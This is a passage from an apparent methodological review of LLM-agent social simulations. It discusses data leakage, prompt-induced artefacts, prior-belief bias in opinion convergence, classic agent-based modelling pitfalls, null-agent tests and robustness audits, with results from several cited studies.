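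Yang also argues that additive models rule out a negative correlation between individual gain and group pull across LLMs. That holds only if all the LLMs combine their neighbours in the same way. Suppose one LLM has a gain of 0.1 and adds up five neighbours, for a group pull of 0.5, while another has a gain of 0.2 and averages its five neighbours, for a pull of 0.2. Both are additive, but the LLM with the smaller gain responds more to the group. DeepSeek's near-zero group pull is therefore better evidence against additive models than the negative correlation is.

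The correlation is also uncertain. It was −0.48 over 15 models, with a p-value of 0.07, which Yang calls suggestive. The experiment changed the format as well as the number of neighbours, because the single neighbour gave a number and the group gave written arguments. The format alone had a large effect. When the single neighbour wrote an argument instead, the gain rose to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and fell to 0.27 for DeepSeek, which reversed their order. When everyone used numbers, a group of five had about three times the effect of one neighbour on Claude and almost four times the effect on GPT-5.5, which an additive model allows. It is still hard to explain why DeepSeek moved by 0.27 for one written argument and by almost nothing for a group of them.

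*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (Gu, Cao and Zhu, 2026) isolated the effect of meeting size more cleanly, by arranging meetings among six agents so that every pair met equally often under each schedule. Replacing some three-person meetings with fewer five-person ones typically changed the group's support for a proposal by 4.4 percentage points. Changing who met whom in three-person meetings changed it by 2.6 points. In all six models tested, larger meetings moved opinion towards the initial majority, by 1.7 points on average.

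These shifts are small, but Gu and colleagues measured only one response, and many rounds of discussion could enlarge them. Adding up the influence of individual neighbours overestimated their combined effect in most of the models. In all six models, influence grew much more slowly than group size, and four people had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two. A modeller who records only how often each pair of agents talks would therefore miss part of what determines the result.

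### Measuring agents where they will act

Individual measurements can predict a total very well if they cover the situations that agents will face. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. The prompt gave each agent the post, the number of accounts the agent followed (k) and the number of those accounts that had shared the post (m). An agent that chose not to share decided again whenever m rose.

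The researchers measured the chance f(m, k) of sharing in a single decision, using 200 calls to the LLM for each combination. An agent with m sharing contacts has had up to m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k))

If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing a post at each decision, it has a 41% chance of having shared it after five decisions. Given these probabilities, standard equations for spreading on a network closely predicted the results of the full LLM simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

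The fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared a post was not enough to predict whether the agent would share it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The researchers also tried a single response curve averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the curve's predictions of a post's reach were wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. The curve gave a great deal of weight to rare, well-connected agents. Curves with more sensible weights did better but still produced errors in every case.

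The direction of the error depended on the post, so no single correction could work for every post. For most combinations of post and network, the averaged curve made posts spread too easily, but it made a post about gun rights spread too little on a sparse network. An agent with three contacts had an 82% chance of sharing this post once one of them had shared it, while the averaged curve gave 45%. The averaged curve therefore missed a cascade that grew from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%.

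Baumann and Starnini point out that their successful prediction was to be expected, because the agents had no memory and each decision depended only on the post, m and k. But covering up to 155 contacts still took more than two million model calls per post, and agents with personas, memories and conversations face far more situations than anyone could list. The experiment also used only one small model, Mistral 7B, and tested predictions about LLM agents rather than people.

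Measurements from one model may not apply to another either. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), Llama agents often abandoned polarised starting opinions, while Gemma agents on identical networks largely kept theirs.

### When a matching total is enough

A simulation that models individuals inaccurately may still forecast totals accurately under conditions close to those already tested. All three rules in the cooperation example correctly predict that 40% will cooperate in the next round, as long as nothing changes.

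Simulations used to explore possible mechanisms need a different kind of evidence. Taillandier and colleagues accept LLM agents for suggesting hypotheses if the pattern they produce persists with new random numbers, reworded prompts and a different model, and if data could still refute it. Such a pattern may be worth investigating even if it doesn't match any particular human total.

A simulation that matches the original total may still get the effect of an intervention wrong. In the cooperation example, the bonus raised the total by 5, 10 or 25 points, depending on a rule that could not be inferred from the original total. The cooperation experiment included a real change of this kind, in which people and LLM agents also played with neighbours who changed at random after every round.

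| Network | Players | Cooperation with fixed neighbours | With changing neighbours | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | People | 36.8% | 29.2% | −7.6 |
| Lattice | LLM agents | 29.1% | 23.8% | −5.3 |
| Uneven | People | 40.5% | 32.2% | −8.3 |
| Uneven | LLM agents | 31.4% | 36.1% | +4.7 |

On the lattice, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect of changing neighbours, and roughly its size, but on the uneven network it got the direction wrong. Anyone who had used it to decide whether to keep people with the same neighbours on that network would have chosen the policy under which people cooperated less. The simulated total there was closer to the human one with changing neighbours than with fixed ones, so someone who compared only the totals would have seen an improvement. These simulated figures come from single runs, and repeating them would show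 how stable the reversal is.

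## Outcomes that come from the model's training or the prompt

Suppose six LLM agents discuss how much of the Earth's surface is water, and all end up at 71%. They may have persuaded one another, but 71% is the correct figure, so each might have given it alone. In that case their agreement is an artefact, which is an outcome that looks emergent but did not come from interaction.

An LLM may also reproduce an experiment's result because its training text includes papers about that experiment. The prompt can produce a result too, if it reveals what the researchers expect or tells the agents to behave that way. A population that reaches an outcome for one of these reasons can look exactly like one that reaches it through interaction between agents.

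### The dispute over the naming game

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the naming game, in which Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that LLM agents playing in random pairs settled on a single letter. One of the two objections Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* is that the program itself makes agreement more likely. After two agents match, the code cuts their lists of candidates down to the one that matched, so they are more likely to choose it again.

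Their main objection is data leakage, which means that the test material was in the model's training data. The naming game is a coordination game, in which players gain by choosing the same action. An LLM that recognises this may have learned from the literature that players should repeat a successful choice, and that groups of such players tend to settle on one convention. Researchers can't tell from the record of choices whether agents used that knowledge or developed a convention by themselves, because the record would be the same in both cases.

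To test for prior knowledge of the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its rules to 14 LLMs, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating the successful choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would converge, though many did so correctly. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing letters with unusual symbols would hide the game's structure. Models would not recognise a completely new game, but researchers would then also have to show how people behave in it.

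Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that cutting down the list is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't make agreement across the population trivial. If one pair settles on F and another on J, each pair tends to stick with its own letter, which makes it harder for everyone to agree. They are right, but agents with a few simple rules also reach consensus in the original naming game, without an LLM. These agents serve as null agents here, and their consensus shows that convergence alone is no evidence of any social ability in LLMs.

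On leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models' answers described two players rather than a population. They asked several models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or many, and every answer was one player. Knowing that two players should stick with a successful letter doesn't tell an agent how to bring a population into agreement. If every agent had always kept its first successful letter, the population would have stayed divided.

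This is a good answer to the suggestion that the agents were reproducing a known result about populations, but a weaker answer to the suggestion that they were using a rule of thumb from their training data. An agent might have learned from texts on game theory to repeat whatever worked in its last few games and to switch after repeated failures. A population of such agents could converge even if none of them had any information that a population existed.

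Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite results that no one would find in a textbook, such as which letter wins. Committed agents overturned established letters, and populations running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, although the standard advice is to keep a convention that works. An agent that remembers only five games also can't tell that a committed minority is present, so it can't be copying published experiments on tipping points. The collective preference for certain letters presumably comes from training, which shapes how an agent responds to each history of wins and losses, but the agents' interactions determine which histories occur.

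The reply concedes that it is difficult to test conclusively whether a model that recognises a game also acts on that knowledge. It also concedes that when Flint Ashery and colleagues informally questioned LLMs about the ultimatum game, a famous bargaining experiment, most of the models said they based their choices on the literature.

I think the reply rebuts the claim that the models recited a known outcome. But it doesn't show that LLM agents coordinate for the same reasons as people, so leakage remains a serious problem for anyone who treats a match with human results as evidence that LLMs can stand in for people. Leakage also affects people. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

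### Testing recognition instead of asking about it

A model's answers about an experiment show what information it can reproduce, but not whether that information affects its choices. Researchers can test this by changing the details that make the experiment recognisable.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment for an LLM. Asch's participants said which of several lines matched a reference line, after other people in the room had all given the same wrong answer. About 37% of answers followed the group. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer before the LLM responded. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or presented the task as routine.

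When the prompt didn't name the experiment, all three models tested followed the group in less than 1% of trials. Naming it made no difference to the two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of trials. When Bose also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, that rate fell to 39.2%. In the trials where gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer but then gave the group's answer.

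A researcher who had mentioned Asch in the prompt would have found strong conformity, but it disappears without the name. The name may work as an instruction to conform, as well as helping a model recognise the experiment. The model, gpt-oss-120B, may well have recognised the unnamed version, which used Asch's own task, but it still didn't conform.

Another method is to change the payoffs so that repeating the famous result is no longer a good strategy. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tried this on twelve small open-weight models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so that it would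 earn more by rejecting any offer below 40, and presented every model with the same offers from 10 to 50.

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, behaved accordingly. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the usual human threshold but lost it points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Behaviour like Qwen3-32B's suggests that a model is recalling the human result, while Qwen3-8B's suggests that it isn't responding to the payoffs. An average rejection rate would not separate these explanations.

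Qwen3-32B showed a similar remnant in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People often defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict their behaviour in any of the tests. This makes questioning a weaker test, because a model may name the experiment without using the usual result, or may have learned that result without being able to name the experiment. Searching the agents' explanations for telltale words has the same limitation. In the forecasting market described earlier, Saxena and colleagues found the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 explanations by o3. This suggests that o3 treated the market as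 an experiment, but not that it was copying the outcome.

Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game shows that a researcher can easily mistake another artefact for memory. In five models, each of the first twenty pairs of agents agreed on the first name in the list, although random choices would match only one time in ten. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention instead of forming one, but every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable answer with the first name.

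Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list of names in its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five models still converged on the same names as before, but they took 75 to 129 interactions. In the earlier runs they had converged by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the program could detect a convention. Part of the earlier agreement therefore came from the names' positions in the list. Another part came from a shared preference for certain names, since the same names won, and the agents had to resolve the remaining mismatches by interacting. Rule-based agents in the classic naming game, which have no such preference, took a median of 2,076 interactions.

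### When the target is a population of AI agents

Leakage matters less to someone who wants to know how AI agents treat each other. An LLM agent trained on text about coordination games will still be influenced by that text when it is deployed, so the influence is part of the behaviour under study. Flint and colleagues take this view in their work on group size, which is about the risks of deploying many LLM agents together. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a large audit of LLM simulations, exempts studies of machine populations from its rules.

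Such a study can still be misleading if its test resembles a textbook game that the agents recognise and the real task doesn't. Agents may coordinate well when a researcher lists two actions and their payoffs, but fail to see the same problem when they have to agree on delivery times in a long exchange of emails. The researcher therefore needs to check whether the agents would recognise the problem in their actual work.

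### Prompts that reveal or dictate the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets six requirements for simulations used to make claims about people. It applies them in an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Requirement | What it means | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
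| Interaction | Agents respond to each other or to a shared environment, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on human data, not only on a theoretical model | 36.1% |

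(The percentages leave out simulations whose papers gave too little information.)

Only 14 of the 576 met all six requirements. The requirements of minimal control and unawareness bear most directly on whether the prompt produced the result. To check unawareness, the researchers gave the simulations' instructions to LLMs and asked what the experiment was about. An earlier version of the paper reported that GPT-4o and Qwen-3 identified the underlying experiment in 53.1% of cases. The September 2026 version reports 65.2% for six newer models. Recognition was most common for bargaining games, at about 95%, compared with 25% for open-ended societies.

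The paper concludes that more capable models make the problem worse, since older models averaged 50.8% in a pilot review. But that review covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from differences between the two sets of studies. The test also requires models to guess the purpose of an experiment, which an agent playing a game may never do.

The same six models judged that 50.6% of prompts steered agents unnecessarily, but this figure depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6-Terra found unnecessary steering in 72% of the prompts, and Gemini-3.7-Flash found it in 27%. The models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to object to personality descriptions that the human judges considered legitimate.

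### Five studies repeated without the cues

The researchers then repeated five published experiments with revised designs.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the news | 32.8% believed it |
| Social balance | Hid the list of friends and enemies, and let agents talk | 60.7% balanced | 34.4% balanced |
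| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass the message on accurately | Message stayed close to the original | Message drifted significantly faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced counts of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents often switched to the others' answer | Weaker effect, absent in some versions |
| Network growth | Hid how many friends each agent had, and let agents talk | A few agents gained very many friends | Same broad pattern |

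Only the network growth result clearly persisted. The comparison used 300 agents, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two networks, but the pattern doesn't seem to depend on showing agents who is popular.

The fake-news experiment gives the clearest evidence that a prompt caused a result. The researchers told the agents that people tend to believe what fits their existing views, and instructed them to do the same. Deleting this passage from the prompt cut the share of believers by about two fifths. Agents with no such instruction behaved more like agents given the opposite instruction than like the original ones. When the researchers reworded the prompts, a gap of 16 percentage points remained between the original and revised designs, so the effect wasn't just a response to any change of wording.

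Social balance theory holds that groups of three people tend towards balance, meaning that all three are friends, all three are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. In the original design, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. The researchers tested several changes separately. Making the theory harder to recognise lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, while letting agents interact hardly changed it. The agents' recognition of the theory therefore seems to explain most of the original result.

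A figure such as 60.7% should also be compared with the result for null agents. If each of the three pairs tossed a coin to become friends or enemies, five of the eight possible groups, or 62.5%, would be balanced. If each agent instead tossed a coin for its opinion of each of the others, and only mutual friendship or hostility counted, about 8% of groups would be balanced.

The herd experiment is harder to interpret because the revised design changed both what agents could recognise and the information they had. Agents in the original saw how many others had chosen each answer, while agents in the revised version had to infer this from a conversation. Yang found that LLMs can respond quite differently to numbers and to written arguments, so the weaker effect in the revised version may not mean that the original agents were producing the result the researcher expected because they recognised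 the experiment.

A revised simulation that no longer produces the original result isn't necessarily closer to how people behave. Real people show confirmation bias. Without the instruction, the agents often asked for "independent verification" of the news, and in nearly all simulations of scientific misinformation, they all rejected the false claim within five rounds. A human population is unlikely to behave this way. The experiment shows that the original study couldn't present the agents' bias as emergent, but it doesn't show how fake news spreads among biased people.

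Writing a trait into the agents can be legitimate when a study asks what follows from that trait, and *The PIMMUR Principles* makes a similar allowance. Schelling's 30% rule is also an instruction, but the 70% segregation is still emergent because the rule doesn't specify it. The problem arises when the reported finding merely restates the instruction.

The researchers chose these five experiments partly because each already broke one of the rules and had public code, so the results don't show how many of the 576 simulations would fail in the same way. The paper suggests dealing with recognition more thoroughly by using LLMs trained only on historical texts, which could not describe experiments devised later.

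### Groups that converge on the model's own answer

Hiding the experiment doesn't help if the agents already share an opinion about the subject. Starting a population from opposite majorities in separate runs can reveal this bias. Yang measures it by starting groups at different average opinions and comparing where they end up.

The test follows from a simple model. In each round, an agent puts a weight of γ on the average opinion of its neighbours, where γ is the coupling gain. It puts a weight of q on p, the answer the model itself holds, and the remaining weight on the opinion it started with. If all agents have equal influence overall, averaging among neighbours doesn't change the group's average opinion m. After a round, that average is therefore

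γm + qp + (1 − γ − q)m₀

where m₀ is the starting average. Once the group is at rest, this expression equals m, which gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = q/(1 − γ)

The number κ is the share of the final average that comes from the model's own answer. Interaction multiplies a weak pull here, as it did near the critical point in the majority model. With q = 0.1, κ is 0.1 if agents ignore each other, but 0.5 if γ is 0.8.

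Yang fits a straight line, with slope 1 − κ, to the final averages plotted against the starting averages. The bias is the average shift from start to finish, κ(p − m₀). A slope near 1 with no bias is consistent with averaging, and a slope near 0 means that the final average is close to the model's answer regardless of the starting average.

For the share of the Earth's surface that is water, p is 71. If one group starts at 15 and another at 90, pure averaging leaves both where they started, so the slope is 1 and the bias is 0. If both groups move all the way to the model's answer, they end at 71 and the slope is 0. One group has risen by 56 and the other has fallen by 19, so the bias is 18.5. If κ is 0.5, the groups end at 43 and 80.5, and the slope is (80.5 − 43)/(90 − 15) = 0.5.

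The slope is necessary because the bias can cancel out in the average shift. A group starting at 52 would rise 19 points to reach 71, and a group starting at 90 would fall 19 points, so their average shift would be zero even though both groups had ended at the model's answer.

Yang measured the slope for three facts, with three runs for each starting point:

| Model | Water on Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the human body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
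|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups always ended at the model's own answer, while Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages. Yang describes DeepSeek as averaging too, but its slope of 0.34 for oxygen suggests a substantial pull towards the right answer. Even for simple facts, then, the same test can give opposite results for different models, and sometimes for different questions put to one model.

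### Debatable claims and settled facts

Yang used the test to re-examine a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, who found that networks of LLM agents tend to reach consensus and attributed this to an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang ran new groups on four recent models and six issues. For remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the average opinion moved by at most 1.5 points out of 100 in any model, and the slopes were near 1.

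The results were very different for claims that the evidence has settled. For the claim that the Earth is flat, average agreement fell by about 46 points with Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 18 with DeepSeek, but hardly changed with Gemini. For the claim that vaccines are harmful, it fell by 28 points with Claude, 27 with GPT-5.5 and 6.5 with DeepSeek, and again hardly changed with Gemini. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, although the margin of error for the 6.5-point fall excludes zero.

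The formula predicted one of these shifts closely. When asked alone, Claude rated its agreement that the Earth is flat at about 2, while the groups started at an average of about 48. If Claude's own answer completely determined where the groups ended up, their average would fall by about 46 points, and it fell by 46.2.

When the model's answer is at the bottom of the scale, a group may seem to approach that answer when it has only reached the lowest possible opinion, 0. Yang added the three numerical facts for this reason. An answer of 71 is away from both ends of the scale, so groups that rise from 15 and fall from 90 to the same figure can't have been stopped by a boundary.

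Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues had used one explanation for two different effects, averaging on debatable claims and prior belief on settled facts. The new results support this distinction for some recent models, but they can't show how much each effect contributed to the consensus in 2023, because the models in Yang's groups did not exist then.

### What the slope cannot detect

A slope of 1 can occur even when agents don't influence each other. If every agent ignores its neighbours and repeats its starting opinion, the group's average never changes, so the slope is 1 and the bias is 0. A Gemini agent that starts at 15 may stay at 15 only because the prompt assigned it that opinion. To show that agents average their opinions, a researcher also has to check that they start with different opinions and move closer together.

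Averaging can come from the prompt. The test cannot distinguish agents told to seek a compromise from agents that compromise without being told to, because both would produce a slope near 1 with no bias. It would also fail to detect a model that averages because it recognises a famous experiment on opinion.

A slope near 0, however, doesn't prove that interaction had no effect. One agent might remember the right figure and convince the others, as could happen among people. As with conformity, a researcher can check this by hiding the agents' opinions from one another and seeing whether they still move to 71.

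The straight line is a poor model for a population with two stable outcomes. Suppose groups starting at 40 end at 10, and groups starting at 60 end at 90. The slope is then 4, which has no meaning in the formula because κ would have to be negative. Testing only two starting points could also miss the boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes, so a researcher needs to test several across the scale. Yang's groups had only 6 to 10 agents, and larger ones may behave differently.

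Other biases can resemble prior belief. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) presents a statistical method that estimates three of them separately from the effect of interaction: the model's usual position on the topic, a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and a pull towards the agent that speaks first. If agents agree both that nuclear power is safe and that it is dangerous, their consensus reflects the wording and not a belief about nuclear power. Reversing the statement would reveal this, but changing only the starting opinions might not.

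Brockers and colleagues also fine-tuned an LLM on different sets of strongly opinionated statements, some of them misinformation, and the opinion its agents converged on shifted to match. In a simulation of voters, such a consensus would be an artefact of the training. Whoever trains the model could also influence what a real population of AI agents agrees on.

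## Outcomes built into the design, and audits that expose them

Agent-based models had artefacts before language models existed. Every such model has an order in which agents act, a way of rounding numbers and a rule for breaking ties. Papers often leave these details out, but some well-known results turned out to depend on them.

### When everyone moves at once

Nowak and May (1992), in *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid. In each round, every player plays a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. A cooperator earns 1 point from each cooperator it meets, and a defector earns b points, where b is greater than 1. Nobody earns anything from a defector. Each player then copies the strategy of whoever earned the most among itself and its neighbours. Defectors would take over if players met at random, but on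 the grid, with b between 1.8 and 2, both types survived in constantly shifting patterns. About 32% of players cooperated in the long run.

In this program, all players updated their strategies at the same instant. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that real populations are not synchronized in this way. When they kept the same game but updated players one at a time, defectors took over the whole grid.

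A small calculation with b = 1.9 suggests why. Along a straight border between the two types, a cooperator meets six cooperators, including itself, and earns 6. A defector on the other side meets three and earns 5.7. If everyone updates at once, the whole row of defectors switches and cooperation advances by one row. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now meet a fourth cooperator and earn 7.6, while no cooperator nearby earns more than 7. The new cooperator therefore switches back at its next turn. A defector at a corner of its territory meets five cooperators and earns 9.5, more than any cooperator can, so defection keeps spreading from the corners.

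Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* (1994) that cooperators survive one-at-a-time updating over a range of lower values of b. The calculation is consistent with this at b = 1.7, where the defectors beside the new cooperator earn only 6.8, so it keeps cooperating and they switch to cooperation. The general claim that cooperation can survive because players meet only their neighbours therefore held up, but the result at b = 1.9 depended on the update schedule. Simultaneous updating suits insects that breed once a year, but not shoppers, who change their behaviour at different times. A modeller needs to either justify the schedule or report results under both.

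### Rounding errors and rebuilt programs

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard arithmetic, ten deposits of 0.1 add up to 0.9999999999999999, so an agent that waits until it has at least 1 will wait for an eleventh deposit. In *The Ghost in the Model* (2005), Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts traced apparent results in agent-based models to errors of this kind. The error is tiny, but the threshold turns it into a missed action. Agents with the same numbers miss it at the same moment, so a larger population doesn't average the error out. A programmer can check by counting in whole cents, and if the pattern disappears, rounding caused it.

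Faults like these are hard to see in a model's output, so modellers sometimes have someone else rewrite the program from the published description. Edmonds and Hales did this in *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003) for a model in which agents help others whose numerical tags are similar enough to their own. Their two independently written versions agreed with each other but not with the published results, because the description didn't specify which of two agents should reproduce if both had the same score.

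They also found that cooperation collapsed when an agent helped only those whose tags differed from its own by less than its tolerance. The original rule also allowed a difference equal to the tolerance, so agents with identical tags always had to help each other, and much of the cooperation was compulsory.

Re-implementing a model independently can reveal coding mistakes and gaps in the model's description, but not a bad assumption stated clearly in that description, because both programs will contain it. With LLM agents, the two programs won't produce identical runs, so researchers have to compare the range of results over many runs.

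### The null-agent test

A correctly written program can still produce an outcome that doesn't depend on how its agents behave. Null agents can reveal this, as the random traders did in the double auction.

The study that introduced EconAgent reported two familiar economic relations in its simulation with LLM households. Output fell when unemployment rose (Okun's law), with a correlation of −0.918, and inflation tended to be lower when unemployment was higher (the Phillips curve), with a correlation of −0.619. Itkin rebuilt the simulated market and had households decide by coin toss each month whether to work. Their Okun correlation was −0.998, stronger than that of the LLM households.

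Okun's law appears in EconAgent because the number of households that work almost exactly determines output. Suppose each working household makes 10 units. If 60 of 100 households work, output is 600 and unemployment is 40%. If 50 work, output is 500 and unemployment is 50%. Both figures depend on how many households work, so they move in opposite directions whatever makes people work. The relation is an accounting identity, so it is no evidence that the agents behave realistically.

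The Phillips curve has no such shortcut, because wages in the program respond to the balance of supply and demand for goods and not directly to employment. Itkin traced the curve to one habit, working more when prices rise. Simple agents fitted to a policy with this habit produced a correlation of −0.57, although the fitting did not use that figure. Agents fitted to a policy without the habit produced almost no correlation. Changing how households consume over the business cycle could produce a correlation no stronger than about −0.43.

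The test can be written as a procedure:

1. Choose the outcome, and decide what would count as reproducing it before looking at any results.
2. Replace only the agents' decisions, and keep the market, network, schedule and measurements. The simplest null agents choose at random, as often as the original agents did. A stricter version shuffles the original agents' recorded decisions among agents and rounds, which keeps the mix of choices but breaks any link to what the agents saw.
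3. Run both versions many times and compare the results.
4. If the null agents reproduce the outcome, don't count it as evidence about behaviour. If they don't, add one habit at a time to find out which one produces it.

An outcome that passes an audit depends on the agents' behaviour, but that behaviour may differ from people's. When Itkin fitted 100 simulated households to decisions by a DeepSeek model, the Phillips correlation was −0.43 with a plain prompt and +0.04 with a prompt that described inflation in stronger language. When the model reasoned before answering, the correlation was −0.73 with the plain prompt and −0.66 with the stronger one. The correlation also strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, because individual noise averaged out. A researcher could therefore come close to −0.619 by choosing the right prompt and number of households. Testing whether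 real households work more when prices rise requires data on those households.

Settings outside the agents can decide an outcome too. TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, reportedly reproduces the extreme price changes of real markets. Itkin fitted simple traders to LLM decisions and put them in a minimal market. With the same traders, extreme changes were no more common than in a bell curve when orders moved the price moderately, but far more common when orders moved it strongly. In the original Generative Agents town, an invitation to a party reached 13 of 25 agents. In Itkin's reconstruction, it reached about 7 if agents had 4 acquaintances each and about 19 if they had 10, so the published figure may mostly reflect who knew whom.

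### The same persona in three formats

A null-agent test can't detect a result that depends on how the researcher happened to write the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist called TRAILS to detect such results. It sorts design choices into three levels: the agent (its model, persona and memory), the interaction (who acts when, and how) and the system (the network, what agents see, and population size). A separate part covers representation, meaning how the prompt presents the same information.

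The position paper and a follow-up, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested such choices in two simulations with four families of models. The first was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a model. The persona told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive, in prose, as a bullet list or as a table. The follow-up reports these changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

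| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullet list | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
| Prose to table | −1 | −14 | −36 | −8 |
| Bullet list to table | +74 | +63 | 0 | −6 |

With GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98% to 23% when the persona was reformatted as a bullet list. The position paper gives the drop as 76 points, compared with 1 point for DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the change was harmless.

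The last row of the table best isolates the effect of layout, because the bullet list and the table contain the same phrases, while the prose is worded slightly differently. Layout alone therefore had a large effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude. Gemini cooperated about equally under the list and the table, so its drop may come from the wording.

The program counted any answer it couldn't read as defection, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would also appear to reduce cooperation. The program logs these failures, so it is easy to check whether this happened.

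Other changes had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised cooperation by 19 points. Presenting the game's history differently in the prompt changed cooperation by at most 6 points.

Ye and colleagues also tested single agents against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting. For GPT-5.2, results with prose and with a bullet list differed by an average of 27 points against these strategies, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. Results with prose and with a table differed by 59 points against the fixed strategies, but by only 1 point between copies. Someone who tested agents only one at a time would therefore have identified the table as the risky format instead of the bullet list.

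Interaction may be only part of the reason. Paired agents were told that the other player was also a model with the same kind of prompt, while single agents were told that their opponent followed a fixed policy. An agent may cooperate more readily with a copy of itself. Giving both groups the same description of the opponent would separate the effect of interaction from the effect of the description.

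### Audits that disagree

The second simulation had 100 agents on a social network who could post, repost, reply or stay silent about the regulation of AI. Their opinions were fixed, so only their choice of whom to interact with could create an echo chamber. The main measure, assortativity, is 0 if agents interact with their own side as often as chance would predict and 1 if they interact only with their own side. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

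| Level | Change | Effect on assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | No significant effect in either paper |
| Interaction | Chance of acting in a round raised from 0.3 to 0.5 | Not significant in the position paper, +0.068 in the follow-up |
| System | Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | +0.030 in the position paper, +0.001 (not significant) in the follow-up |
| System | More initial ties between like-minded agents | Rose from 0.142 to 0.287 in the position paper |
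| System | Different sides in the best-connected positions | Not significant in the position paper |
| Representation | Persona in prose instead of bullet points | −0.194 in the follow-up |

The two papers tested the same model with 30 runs per setting but disagree about which of two settings matters. The follow-up used stricter statistics, but that can't explain the result for feed size, because the follow-up's margin of error, from −0.018 to 0.021, excludes the earlier estimate of 0.030. So an audit can also fail to replicate, and 30 runs per setting don't protect against every difference between two versions of an experiment.

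The effect of the persona's format also differed between models. Writing the persona in prose reduced the share of interactions within the same side by 5 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but increased it by 7 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

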